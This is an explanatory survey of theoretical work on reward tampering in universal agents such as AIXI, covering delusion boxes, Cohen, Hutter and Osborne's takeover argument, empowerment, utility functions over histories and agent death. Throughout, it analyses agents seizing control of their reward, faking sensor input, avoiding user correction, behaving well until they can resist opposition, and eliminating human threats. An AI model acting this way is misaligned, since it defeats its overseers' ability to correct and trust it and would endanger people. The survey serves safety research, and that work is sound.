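An agent that feeds itself a constant reward is not necessarily harmless. Ring and Orseau compare this to drug use, but they point out that the reward-seeking agent replaces only its reward, so it still sees the world accurately and can still plan. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, and so blind themselves.

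In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau place the agent's program inside the environment, where other things can change it. In a simplified case, the only alternative to the agent's own program is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to report a reward of 0. The agent then receives a reward of 1 exactly as long as its program stays intact, so the optimal reward maximiser behaves just like an agent whose only aim is to survive. Ring and Orseau do not prove an equally exact result for agents that are still learning, but they expect those agents to behave the same way in the limit. They mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways a goal-seeking agent might find a state safe enough for using the box.

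*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) applies similar reasoning to AIXI without assuming a special device. One of AIXI's computable hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer. This hypothesis is true, so it will probably come to dominate the agent's beliefs. If any policy would then let AIXI take over the world and set its own reward to the maximum for the rest of its life, AIXI will find and follow it. It would treat people who might interfere as threats to neutralise. The designers cannot prevent this by giving rewards more carefully, because even if they reward only good work, the reward still depends on which key is pressed.

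### The argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne extended the argument beyond AIXI to any sufficiently advanced agent that plans over the long term towards a goal in an environment it has to learn about. Cohen and Hutter concluded in The Decoder that deploying such a reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. The argument depends on six assumptions. Cohen later restated them, with his doubts about each, in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

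Suppose the owner of a household robot types a score into a panel every evening, and the panel sends this number to the robot as its reward. So far, each score has matched how well the robot kept the house. The task hypothesis is that the reward depends on the state of the house. The signal hypothesis is that the reward is whatever number the panel sends. Both fit the past scores equally well, but they predict different rewards if the robot types in a score itself.

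The argument assumes that an advanced agent is at least as good as a person at coming up with hypotheses about its environment, so it will think of the signal hypothesis. Cohen gives the example of an agent treating a depressed patient. The agent could hardly outperform a human therapist if it were worse at guessing what caused the depression. The assumption needs no such defence for AIXI, since AIXI's mixture contains every computable environment from the start.

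The argument also assumes that the agent rationally weighs the benefits and drawbacks of learning. AIXI does this by definition, but other agents might not. For example, designers may keep an agent close to imitating people or make it pessimistic about unfamiliar actions. Cohen gives a 40 per cent chance that, even among very advanced agents whose developers made no effort to avoid this assumption, at least 40 per cent would violate it. He describes all his figures as deliberately optimistic.

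A further assumption is that the agent has no large built-in bias against the signal hypothesis. Cohen admits that some agents would have one. For an agent that has seen only chessboards, "the world is a chessboard and winning is rewarded" is far simpler than a hypothesis about Earth, a computer simulating chess, and a memory cell that records the winner. He expects this advantage to disappear for agents that work in the real world, because they need a detailed model of it anyway. A program that already describes the house, the owner and the panel needs few extra bits to single out the panel, and might need more to define a well-kept house. For AIXI, the bias depends on how much longer one program is than the other, which depends partly on the choice of universal computer.

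The agent must also be able to test which hypothesis is true, and must expect to lose little reward by testing, whichever is true. In the example, the robot gives up at most one evening's score. Cohen argues that anyone who denies this assumption has a heavy burden of proof, because the agent needs to find only one such test, and an advanced agent has a vast number of plans to search. Still, he gives a 30 per cent chance that the assumption fails for at least 30 per cent of very advanced agents.

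The remaining two assumptions concern what the agent can achieve. One is that an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably achieve anything that no conceivable theoretical argument rules out. Cohen thinks there could be such an argument if a sealed room kept an agent and its operator away from the outside world until all the rewards had been given. The other assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win, including a contest with people over control of the reward. Cohen applies this assumption only to agents capable of taking over the world, not to human-level agents.

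AIXI's definition guarantees neither of these. If an agent's only actions are chess moves and nobody acts on them outside the game, perfect inference may let it fully understand the memory cell that holds its reward, but gives it no means of changing that cell. The case that AIXI would want to control its reward is therefore much stronger than the case that it would succeed, which depends on what its actions can affect.

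### When does a test pay?

The cost of a test can be compared with its benefit in the case of the robot. Suppose that normal work earns 0.8 each evening. If the signal hypothesis is true, typing in its own score earns the robot 1. If it is false, this earns 0 for that evening, and the robot can go back to work the next day. Let $p$ be the probability of the signal hypothesis, let the task hypothesis be the only alternative, and let $H$ be the number of evenings left, including the one used for the test. The expected totals are

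$$V(\text{work}) = 0.8H, \qquad V(\text{test}) = pH + (1-p)\cdot 0.8(H-1).$$

The test comes out ahead by $0.2pH - 0.8(1-p)$, which is positive when

$$H > \frac{4(1-p)}{p}.$$

If the two hypotheses are equally likely, the robot needs a horizon of more than 4 evenings for trying the box to be worthwhile. If the signal hypothesis has a probability of only 0.01, the robot needs more than 396 evenings, or about thirteen months. It can therefore have reason to try tampering even if it thinks tampering probably won't work, as long as it has enough time left to collect the reward if tampering does work. This threshold is much easier to reach than Ring and Orseau's 0.83 because their comparison between using the box and leaving it alone omits the option of trying it once and stopping.

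A bias against the signal hypothesis quickly lengthens the required horizon. If the signal hypothesis's program is $k$ bits longer than the task hypothesis's, AIXI's prior makes the task hypothesis $2^k$ times as likely, and the required horizon is $4 \cdot 2^k$ evenings. Ten extra bits make it 4,096 evenings, or about eleven years, and twenty make it more than eleven thousand years. Discounting also makes the robot less inclined to test. With geometric discounting at $\gamma = 0.95$, the total weight on all evenings, including the present one, is 20 times the present evening's weight, so the robot tests only if $p$ is above $1/6$.

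But neither protection is secure, because $p$ can rise without any deliberate test. Suppose the owner means to type 0.8 after a day of good work but accidentally types 0.3. The error refutes a task hypothesis that predicted 0.8 with certainty, while the signal hypothesis passes a test that the robot did not arrange. Over the years, typing errors and power cuts would provide many such tests. Task hypotheses that allow for noise would survive longer, but would lose some weight each time the reward from the panel did not match the state of the house.

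The calculation leaves out several things, most importantly what happens after a failed attempt. If the owner responds by switching the robot off for good, the test has an expected reward of $pH$, compared with $0.8H$ for not testing, so it is worthwhile only if $p$ exceeds 0.8, however long the horizon. Preparation also takes time. If the robot must spend 100 evenings earning nothing before it can reach the panel, then with $p = 0.5$ it needs a horizon of more than 904 evenings instead of 4. Success may also be temporary, because an owner who notices can unplug the panel. A robot that foresees this has a reason to behave well until it can keep control against opposition, so good behaviour during a trial period would be weak evidence that it is safe.

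The threshold also depends on the reward for honest work. If the robot normally earns $r$ instead of 0.8, the threshold becomes $\frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$. Raising $r$ to 0.99 lifts the threshold for $p = 0.5$ from 4 evenings to 99, and at $r = 1$ the robot has nothing to gain. However, an owner who gives the full reward every evening regardless of what the robot does teaches it nothing about how to keep a house.

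### Do trained systems want reward at all?

The AI researcher Alex Turner argues that conclusions about reward maximisers do not carry over to the systems that people actually train. In the methods he mainly considers, a training program adjusts a neural network after each reward, strengthening whatever computations led to it. If a trainer rewards a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin, the training strengthens the robot's habits of recognising rubbish and carrying it. The robot may later work out that the button causes these adjustments, but it never acted in order to get them, so it has no particular reason to want them. It might even avoid pressing the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons and less rubbish would reach the bin. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but did not produce people who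 care about that above all else.

This reply doesn't apply to AIXI, as Turner accepts. AIXI's decision rule includes the sum of future rewards, and AIXI searches directly for the actions that make that sum largest. It has no separate training stage in which it could come to care about rubbish instead. Turner argues that real systems do not approach AIXI as they improve, so we can learn little about their behaviour from AIXI's. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports, however, that the essayist Gwern considers reward to be the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

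Cohen replies that some tasks cannot be done well without thinking about where reward comes from. For example, to do well at a series of unfamiliar video games, playing each fifty times, an agent must use the score as a clue, form ideas about what produces it and act on them. Once the agent has learned this strategy, it should at least consider using it elsewhere, and would find that it works there too. People do not usually maximise the chemical rewards in their brains, but Cohen attributes this to innate drives, such as sexual attraction, that they did not have to learn through reward.

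The video games show that a capable agent must sometimes reason about reward, but not that it will want reward for its own sake. A player can study the scoring rules in order to win without wanting to edit the scoreboard. However, whenever doing the task well doesn't maximise the score during training, an agent that pursues the score will earn more reward, and training will favour it. What a system ends up wanting probably depends on how often this happens and on what it could already think about beforehand. Turner conceded in 2025 that language models, which learn from large amounts of text before anyone trains them with rewards, may think about reward early enough for the training to reinforce those thoughts.

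### Would the agent seek power even without a reward for it?

In all these arguments, the agent seeks power because power leads to reward. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that a universal agent would also seek power for another reason. Empowerment measures how far an agent's actions determine what happens next. Formally, it is the greatest possible mutual information between a sequence of actions and the history that follows, meaning the number of bits that history reveals about which actions the agent took. An agent facing eight doors, each leading reliably to a different place, has three bits of empowerment, while an agent whose actions have no effect has none.

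Hayashi and Takahashi work with Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. Its prediction $\zeta$ is a weighted mixture of policies, which should come to resemble the optimal policy $\pi^*$. Leaving out the averages and the sum over time steps, their central equation is

$$\mathcal{E} = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \zeta) + I.$$

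Here $I$ is the mutual information between actions and outcomes, and $\mathcal{E}$, the variational empowerment, is an estimate of $I$ that relies on $\zeta$. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies differ and is zero when they are the same. Hayashi and Takahashi argue that, as the agent learns, this difference shrinks to zero and $\mathcal{E}$ reaches its maximum. They conclude that universal agents maximise empowerment and therefore tend to seek power.

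The equation follows from the definitions by simple algebra. Earlier work on Self-AIXI proved that, under suitable conditions, its expected reward approaches AIXI's. The conclusion about power does not follow from these two results. When $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ falls to zero, $\mathcal{E}$ rises only as far as $I$, so the estimate has become accurate but the agent may have no more control than before. Suppose the optimal policy is to press one button forever. Self-AIXI can learn to predict this perfectly, yet $I$ is zero, because actions that never vary carry no information. Empowerment is defined as a maximum over all ways of choosing actions, but the derivation uses the policy that maximises reward, which need not be the one that maximises empowerment.

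Hayashi and Takahashi also describe an agent choosing between two regions that offer the same short-term reward, one of which leaves it more options. An agent that values empowerment would indeed pick the region with more options, but the example assumes that AIXI values empowerment, which is what they need to show. They call their results "primarily conceptual" and report no experiments.

If they are right, replacing reward with another goal would not remove the danger. They warn that even an AI scientist that pursues truth out of pure curiosity could come into conflict with people, and the same would apply to the knowledge-seeking agent that Ring and Orseau recommend. A weaker form of this warning does not depend on a theory of empowerment, since Ring and Orseau observe that their knowledge-seeking agent must stop the environment from changing its program to keep learning.

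## Can a utility function over whole histories replace the reward?

AIXI can gain by tampering with its reward because the reward is a number that reaches it from outside. A designer could stop sending one. In 2011, the AI researcher Daniel Dewey described a universal agent whose designer writes a function $U$ that scores every possible history, and builds $U$ into the decision rule. The agent follows the policy that maximises

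$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}\big[U(a_1o_1a_2o_2\ldots a_mo_m)\big],$$

where $m$ is the last cycle of its life. Its percepts contain observations but no rewards. Dewey called this an observation-utility maximiser.

In the earlier example, the household robot's owner typed a score into a panel every evening. If $U$ instead counts the evenings on which the robot's camera shows a clean floor, the robot has no reason to touch the panel, because typing into it doesn't change the camera's picture of the floor.

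The robot also has no reason to rewrite $U$ so that every history gets the top score. It compares futures by its current $U$, which gives a low score to a future where the robot leaves the floor dirty, because that history contains few pictures of clean floors. Dewey's point was that the agent aims for a future to which it assigns a high utility today, rather than one in which it will assign a high utility. The exception is a $U$ that directly values histories in which the agent alters itself.

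### Is this reward learning under another name?

Bill Hibbard objected that every observation-utility maximiser is equivalent to a reward maximiser. If the reward is 0 in every cycle before the last, and the last reward equals $U$ of the whole history, then the total reward equals the utility. The two agents therefore behave identically, and Dewey's argument against reward maximisers applies equally to his own agent.

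Dewey replied that nobody can simply stipulate the rewards. They are part of the percept, so the environment determines them. Suppose a device computes $U$ and sends the result to the agent as its last reward. Honest work leads to a history with a utility of 0.8 and a reward of 0.8. Rewiring the device leads to a history with a utility of 0.1 and a reward of 1. Dewey's agent compares the utilities and does the work, while AIXI compares the rewards and rewires the device. Hibbard's translation is exact only if the device cannot fail, and AIXI's mixture always includes environments in which it can.

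Another critic, Curt Welch, argued that any physical machine following Dewey's rule needs one part that calculates expected values and another that picks the action with the highest value. He argued that the calculating part then acts as the rewarder, and a clever enough machine will have an incentive to tamper with it. Dewey's answer is the same as for rewriting $U$. The machine scores each predicted future with its present evaluator, and breaking the evaluator tomorrow does not raise any of today's scores. I find this convincing for the mathematical agent, because its definition guarantees that it scores futures this way. It is less clear that engineers could build a machine that keeps to the definition when its evaluator is stored in memory the machine can access.

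### Filling the open slot

Laurent Orseau's general agent $A^\rho$ combines a belief $\rho$ over histories with any choice of utility function. Wyeth and Hutter write that this framework hints at a wide class of utility functions but does not develop it rigorously. They consider the knowledge-seeking agents the most interesting examples.

These agents come in two versions. The "square" agent gives a history $h$ the utility $-\rho(h)$, and the "Shannon" agent gives it $-\log_2 \rho(h)$, so both prefer histories they considered improbable. Suppose such an agent can either look again at a wall it knows well or open a drawer it thinks equally likely to hold a key or a coin. Looking at the wall has one certain outcome, with a utility of $-1$ for the square agent and 0 for the Shannon agent. Opening the drawer has two possible outcomes, each with probability 0.5, so its expected utility is $-0.5$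 for the square agent and 1 for the Shannon agent. Both agents therefore open the drawer, without anyone else having to score the outcomes.

If all the agent's hypotheses are deterministic, every surprise rules some of them out, but if some involve chance, the agent can be surprised without learning anything. The Shannon agent gains one bit of utility from every toss of a fair coin, even after it is certain that the coin is fair. A utility function over histories can therefore fail to capture what its designer meant even when the agent has no channel to tamper with.

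In *Universal agents and utility functions* (2012), Anja Heinisch proposed replacing the reward with a utility function that expresses human goals. She pictures AIXI watching bars on a screen and trying to make them as high as possible, without connecting them to any pattern in the world. A utility function can instead refer to the patterns in the agent's history that the designer cares about.

Heinisch calls this approach both "strictly harder" and "strictly safer" than giving rewards. It is harder because the designer has to know the utility function in advance. She calls it safer because $U$ can add up any rewards in the percepts, which makes reward a special case. But this shows only that the best utility function is at least as good as the best reward scheme. A particular designer may do worse with a utility function, because someone who fixes $U$ beforehand cannot react to events as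 a teacher giving rewards can.

The approach does remove one limit on what a reward can express. AIXI's rewards have a fixed range and fixed discount weights, so a betrayal that comes to light after a hundred cycles can barely affect the total. $U$ can subtract as much for a late betrayal as for an early one. Heinisch points out that expected utility stays finite even if $U$ has no upper or lower bound, as long as the set of possible percepts is finite, because her agent looks only finitely many cycles ahead and so considers finitely many histories. She calls that finite horizon "a very problematic assumption".

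### When the function itself can change

A utility function stored in a physical memory might change through an accident, a programmer's correction or the agent's own actions. Heinisch considers three agents that know which function $u_k$ will be in force at each cycle $k$:

- Agent 1 scores the whole future by today's function and plans as if that function will stay in force.
- Agent 2 adds up the utility of each cycle according to the function in force at the time.
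- Agent 3 scores everything by the function in force at the end.

She tests them on Orseau and Ring's Simpleton Gambit, which offers an agent maximal utility forever if it agrees to become a simpleton that always takes the same action. Agent 3 always accepts, because the choice will score well under its final utility function. Agent 2 compares the loss under its current utility function with the later gain. If accepting lowers its utility by 5 units now and raises its later utility from 0.8 to 1 per cycle, it accepts when more than 25 cycles remain.

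Agent 1 has a different fault, which one of Heinisch's readers illustrated with a two-move game. At first, the sequence AA is worth 10, AB is worth −1, BA is worth 0 and BB is worth 1. Between the moves, a program swaps the values of AA and AB. Agent 1 plays A, expecting to play A again. After the swap it prefers B, so it ends up with AB, the worst result by its original function. An agent that foresaw the swap would play B first, knowing that it would choose B again, and get 1.

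Another reader suggested an agent that judges every future by its present utility function but predicts its later choices from the functions it will have by then. This agent refuses the Simpleton Gambit if a simpleton would serve its present goal badly. Heinisch said she liked the idea but was unsure what to do with it.

### Scoring simulated futures

Designers may prefer to keep the scoring in a separate program $R$ that they can inspect and update. AIXI would then treat the program's output as a reward to maximise by any means. Everitt and Hutter contrast that rule with one they call simulation optimisation. If $R_t$ is the program installed at the present time $t$, the two rules maximise the expected values of

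$$\sum_{k} \gamma^k r_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k} \gamma^k R_t(a_1o_1\ldots a_ko_k).$$

On the left, the agent predicts the scores it will receive, while on the right, it predicts the course of events and runs today's program on that prediction. Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to use this method, in 2007, for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

Suppose the household robot has a program that scores camera pictures from 0 to 1. Pictures from an evening of real cleaning score 0.8, and pictures of a neglected house score 0.1.

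| What the robot does | Reward it receives | Score by today's program |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans the house | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Overwrites the number that the program sends | 1 | 0.1 |
| Installs a program that always returns 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Tapes a photo of a spotless room over its camera | 1 | 1 |

The robot acts too late to affect $R_t$. Its actions can change only later programs and reward signals, which don't appear in the sum on the right. This removes the incentive for the tampering in the second and third rows. The observations do appear in the sum, because the program has to score something, so the robot still has an incentive to use the photo.

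*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) develops the same idea as "current-RF optimization", where RF stands for reward function. In its grid world, an agent should push diamonds into a goal area, but the installed function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The agent can flip the sign of either reward by standing on a certain tile. It can also pass a user, who corrects the function. An agent that maximises the reward it receives makes both rewards positive and collects both rocks and diamonds. An agent that scores futures by its current, mistaken function has no reason to use the tiles. If it also foresees how a correction would change its later choices, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. It lets the user correct the function, and then collects diamonds, only if it ignores that effect.

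The method depends on the reward function being private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. For an agent that foresees its later choices, the function must also carry no information about what will happen in the world. Otherwise the agent may alter the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

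The approach also faces a practical obstacle, because the agent has to separate predicting events from evaluating them. This is straightforward for a universal agent, which has an explicit model of its environment. But many practical learning programs only estimate how much reward each action will bring. Everitt and Hutter saw no way to separate the two steps in such programs and left the problem open.

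### Why false observations remain

A second grid world isolates the photo problem. The agent sees only four tiles, and the reward function counts the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. On one tile, the agent can stick a picture of a diamond to its camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four parts of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues also imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

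A function that scores the whole history can in principle prevent this, because the history includes the agent's actions. In the grid world, the designer could reward the agent only for one exact sequence of moves that brings the real diamond to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues state the general result that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is a history-based reward function that gives reward only while the agent follows that policy. But a designer who knows the policy could program it directly and would not need an agent to search for one. Designers want a function that rewards success however the agent achieves it, and such a function has to rely on observations that the agent can influence.

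This method is also not enough by itself if the agent can replace the scoring program, because the old program can then no longer lower the agent's score. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining a history-based function with a protection against changes to the function itself, such as scoring futures by the current function.

An agent may also have a reason not to fake its observations. If it shares a camera with the scoring program, covering the lens blinds the agent too, and it may need the camera for something else. This reason disappears if they have separate cameras, and it is weak when a false picture is all the agent needs, as in the case of the car.

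In a more elaborate trick, the agent could build a second set of sensors and actuators, feed perfect pictures to its original camera, and act freely through the new equipment. Everitt and Hutter reply that a universal agent chooses only among policies that map its original percepts to its original actions, so it doesn't consider plans that use other channels. They admit this helps only partly, because the agent can still use its original actions to interfere with its original camera. They also leave open whether a practical approximation of such an agent would stay within the original channels.

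Some failures need no interference. If a courier's receipt looks the same whether or not the letter arrives, a utility function over histories gives both outcomes the same value when the rest of the history is also the same. One response is to let the utility refer to the agent's model of the world. Value learners respond to a separate problem, which is that the designer has to know $U$ beforehand.

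### A goal with no best policy

Dewey's and Heinisch's agents look only a finite number of cycles ahead. If an agent runs forever, some utility functions have no optimal policy. Wyeth and Hutter believe they are the first to define optimal policies rigorously for a general class of utility functions over histories.

In their example of a goal that fails, the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. It gets a reward only the first time it takes action 1, and if this happens at step $t$, the reward is $1 - 1/t$, with no discounting. The agent earns 0.5 by acting at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. Waiting one more step always earns more, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Discounting would remove the difficulty. For example, if the reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $0.95^t$, the best time to act is step 5.

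To exclude such cases, Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous. Take an infinite history $\omega$ and consider all the histories $\omega'$ that agree with it for the first $n$ cycles. The utility function $u$ is continuous if, for every $\omega$,

$$u(\omega) = \lim_{n\to\infty}\, \inf_{\omega'} u(\omega') = \lim_{n\to\infty}\, \sup_{\omega'} u(\omega').$$

In words, as more of a history becomes known, the highest and lowest utilities still possible must both approach the utility of that history. A discounted sum of bounded rewards meets this condition because the rewards still to come matter less and less. The waiting game doesn't meet it, because the history in which the agent never takes action 1 has utility 0, but however long the agent has waited, it could still earn almost 1.

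If the utility function is continuous, an optimal policy always exists. The proof relies on compactness. Because there are finitely many actions and percepts, any infinite sequence of improving policies has a subsequence that settles, decision by decision, on a limiting policy. By continuity, the value of that policy is the limit of the values in the subsequence. The utility function in the waiting game is not continuous. The policies "act at step 10", "act at step 100" and so on have values approaching 1, but they settle on "never act", which is worth 0.

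Continuity limits how a utility function can express ethics. In the same compact setting, it implies that for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ there is a single number $n$ such that nothing after cycle $n$ can change the utility of any history by more than $\varepsilon$. The designer therefore cannot punish betrayal equally heavily at every cycle. For example, a function that gives 1 to every history in which the agent never breaks a promise and 0 to every other history is not continuous, because after any number of kept promises the agent could still break one.

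Continuity is sufficient but not necessary. If the agent has a policy that is certain never to break a promise, that policy is optimal even though this utility function is discontinuous. The theorem also guarantees only that the agent is well defined, so a continuous utility function may still express terrible values.

### Scoring a history that breaks off

Some programs in the universal mixture stop producing predictions, so the agent gives some probability to its history breaking off. Wyeth and Hutter must therefore decide how to value such histories. The original AIXI formula already values them implicitly.

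Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the semimeasure loss as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. The missing probability is here the chance that no further percept arrives. The agent chooses an action only after receiving a percept, so it would never act again, which seems a reasonable definition of death.

This is provably equivalent to an ordinary environment with a death state. The construction adds a death percept, assigns it the missing probability, and makes it repeat forever with a reward of 0. Each new term in the expected sum is a probability multiplied by 0, so every policy keeps its value. AIXI therefore behaves as if death has a reward of 0, although nobody chose this number.

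Shifting all the rewards can change what the agent does. Suppose an agent earns 0.3 in every cycle and could end its life by jumping off a cliff. If we scale the discount weights to add up to 1, living is worth 0.3 and jumping is worth 0, so the agent doesn't jump. If we then subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −0.7 and jumping is still worth 0, so the agent jumps.

In ordinary decision theory, adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, because every policy gains or loses the same amount. Here, adding $c$ changes the value of a policy by

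$$c\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma_t\Big],$$

where $T$ is the last cycle that the agent survives. A positive constant pays the agent for staying alive, and a negative one charges it. Martin and colleagues prove the two extreme cases for an agent that knows its environment. If all rewards are non-negative and some action has positive value, it never chooses certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it chooses certain immediate death whenever it can.

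This matters to a designer who states moral rules as penalties. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 0 in every cycle in which it does nothing wrong and −1 whenever it breaks a promise. Its best possible life is worth 0, the same as death, so any chance of breaking a promise makes death better. The designer can fix this by adding an explicit death state and deliberately choosing the reward for that state.

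Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that the effect might be useful. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became competent enough, perhaps before it could become superintelligent, and the designer would not need to specify a trigger. But a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and designing a relatively safe way for it to destroy itself is difficult.

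Such an agent would also misjudge the danger it is in. It can learn only from histories in which it survived, so each risk it survives makes a safe environment seem more likely. If the true chance of death is 10 per cent per cycle, surviving 20 cycles multiplies the odds in favour of an otherwise identical safe environment by about eight. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated chance of death on the path it follows tends to zero, whatever the true chance is. It can still believe that other actions would kill it, because it gets no evidence that the actions it avoids are safe.

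### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to match a real chance of death. A program that stops making predictions may just be an incomplete theory. On this view, the missing probability belongs to some continuation of the history, but the agent doesn't know which one.

The agent then has a set of admissible probability distributions, called a credal set, instead of a single distribution. Suppose a semimeasure gives probability 0.6 to continuation A and 0.2 to continuation B, the only two possibilities. The missing 0.2 can be divided between them in any way, so A can have any probability from 0.6 to 0.8, and B gets the rest.

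To compare policies, the agent needs a single number. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which for a non-negative utility function is

$$\oint u\,d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(u \geq b)\,db.$$

The integral adds up, over all levels $b$, the probability that the semimeasure definitely assigns to a utility of at least $b$. Suppose A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.4. The utility is certain to be at least 0.4, and each level above that, up to 1, has a definite probability of only 0.6. The integral is therefore $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.76$.

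This equals the expected utility under the worst admissible distribution, which gives all the missing probability to B: $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.76$. If the missing probability were read as the chance of death, with death worth 0, the result would be $0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.68$. The Choquet integral is pessimistic, but only over the ways the history could continue.

For the standard AIXI, the two readings are equivalent. If the possible rewards are non-negative and include 0, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, as death does. The readings can differ when 0 is not a possible reward or when the utility function is not a sum of rewards.

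### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter define a "perilous" environment with two actions. The safe action pays 1 in each cycle. The risky one pays 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a 50 per cent chance that the history ends before the payment arrives. The reward in cycle $t$ has the weight $2^{-t}$, so the weights add up to 1. Under the death reading, always playing safe and always taking the risk are worth

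$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\cdot 1 = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2 = \frac{2}{3}.$$

The second $2^{-t}$ in the risky sum is the chance of surviving through cycle $t$. Playing safe is better.

Now let the agent treat the missing probability as ignorance, and let 1 and 2 be the only possible rewards. The worst continuation after a break pays 1 in every later cycle. The chance that the break has happened by cycle $t$ is $1 - 2^{-t}$, so the risky policy gains

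$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\,(1 - 2^{-t})\cdot 1 = 1 - \frac{1}{3} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

The risky policy's value rises to 4/3. The safe policy, which never risks a break, is still worth 1, so the ranking reverses and the agent now takes the risk. Wyeth and Hutter state only that the risky policy's value exceeds 2/3, so the exact sum is needed to establish the reversal.

Subtracting 1 from each reward, so that the safe action pays 0 and the risky one pays 1, shows how each reading handles a shift:

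| Reading and rewards | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
| Death, rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Death, rewards 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Ignorance, rewards 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

Under the death reading, the shift turns a cautious agent into a reckless one. The Choquet integral has the advantage of preserving the ranking under the ignorance reading, because the worst continuation shifts along with everything else and both values fall by exactly 1.

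However, the Choquet integral is sensitive to which rewards the designer lists as possible, even if the agent will never receive them. Suppose the designer adds 0 to the list, although the environment never gives that reward. The worst continuation now has a reward of 0, so the value of the risky policy falls back to 2/3 and the agent chooses the safe policy.

### Which reading should a designer choose?

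The death reading lets the designer decide what each ending is worth, so an early end could score above a long life of broken promises. The Choquet integral cannot express this preference, because it gives a history that breaks off the value of its worst possible continuation. However, Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous over finite as well as infinite histories. A very long history that breaks off must therefore score almost the same as the infinite histories that continue it, so the designer cannot penalize all deaths, early and late, by the same fixed amount.

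The Choquet integral is, in theory, easier to compute. A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can print rising estimates that converge to it, even if nobody can tell how close the latest estimate is. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if the utility function is continuous, non-negative and lower semicomputable, then so is the Choquet value of the best policy in any lower semicomputable environment. The program that estimates this value cuts histories off at a finite length and scores each by its worst continuation. It keeps trying more policies and longer cutoffs, and records the highest value found so far.

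The death reading has no such guarantee when rewards can be negative. As the program finds more of the probability of a bad event, its estimate of the policy's value falls, so the estimates no longer approach the true value only from below.

The result does not make the agent's choices computable. The lower bounds on the values of two actions can keep rising, and either may later overtake the other, so the agent cannot use them to determine which action is better. Wyeth and Hutter say that the result does not directly improve on Leike and Hutter's earlier result about actions within a small margin of the best. The new result can help to show that a version of AIXI with limits on program length and computing time converges to the ideal.

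Wyeth and Hutter see problems with treating missing probability as death, and they concede that treating it as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. They suggest looking instead for a philosophically justified way to normalise the probabilities, following Solomonoff. Roughly, his method ignores programs that have stopped predicting and rescales the remaining predictions so that they add up to 1. Applying this method directly to the perilous environment would remove the danger and make the risky policy worth 2. Wyeth and Hutter know of no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability, and they describe their analysis as "exploratory and not very deep".

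## Can the goal refer to the world instead of the agent's observations?

A utility function over histories must give a delivered letter and a lost one the same score if the agent sees the same courier's receipt in both cases. Around 2012, several authors proposed scoring the state of the world directly, such as whether the letter arrived, using the agent's existing beliefs about what causes its observations.

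### First a model, then a utility

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* divides the calculation into two steps. The agent infers a model of its environment from its history, then computes utility from the model. Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, gives a compact version in which the agent keeps only one program, where AIXI keeps a mixture of all of them. After the history $h_0$, it picks

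$$q_0 = \arg\max_q P(h_0 \mid q)\,4^{-\ell(q)},$$

where $q$ ranges over finite programs that may involve chance. The base is 4 because there are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, so the weights at length $n$ add up to $2^{-n}$ and the total stays within 1.

Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0, 1. A program that gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 assigns this sequence a probability of $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.128$. A table that lists the three observations assigns it a probability of 1. Each extra bit of program length divides a program's score by 4, so the probabilistic program scores higher if it is at least two bits shorter than the table. No program longer than the table can score higher than the table, so there are only finitely many programs to compare. Hibbard's agent can therefore compute its model, whereas AIXI cannot compute its mixture.

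In the second step, the agent considers the sequences of internal states $z$ that $q_0$ might have passed through while producing the history $h$. A function $u_0$ scores these sequences, and the utility of the history is the average

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\,u_0(h, z).$$

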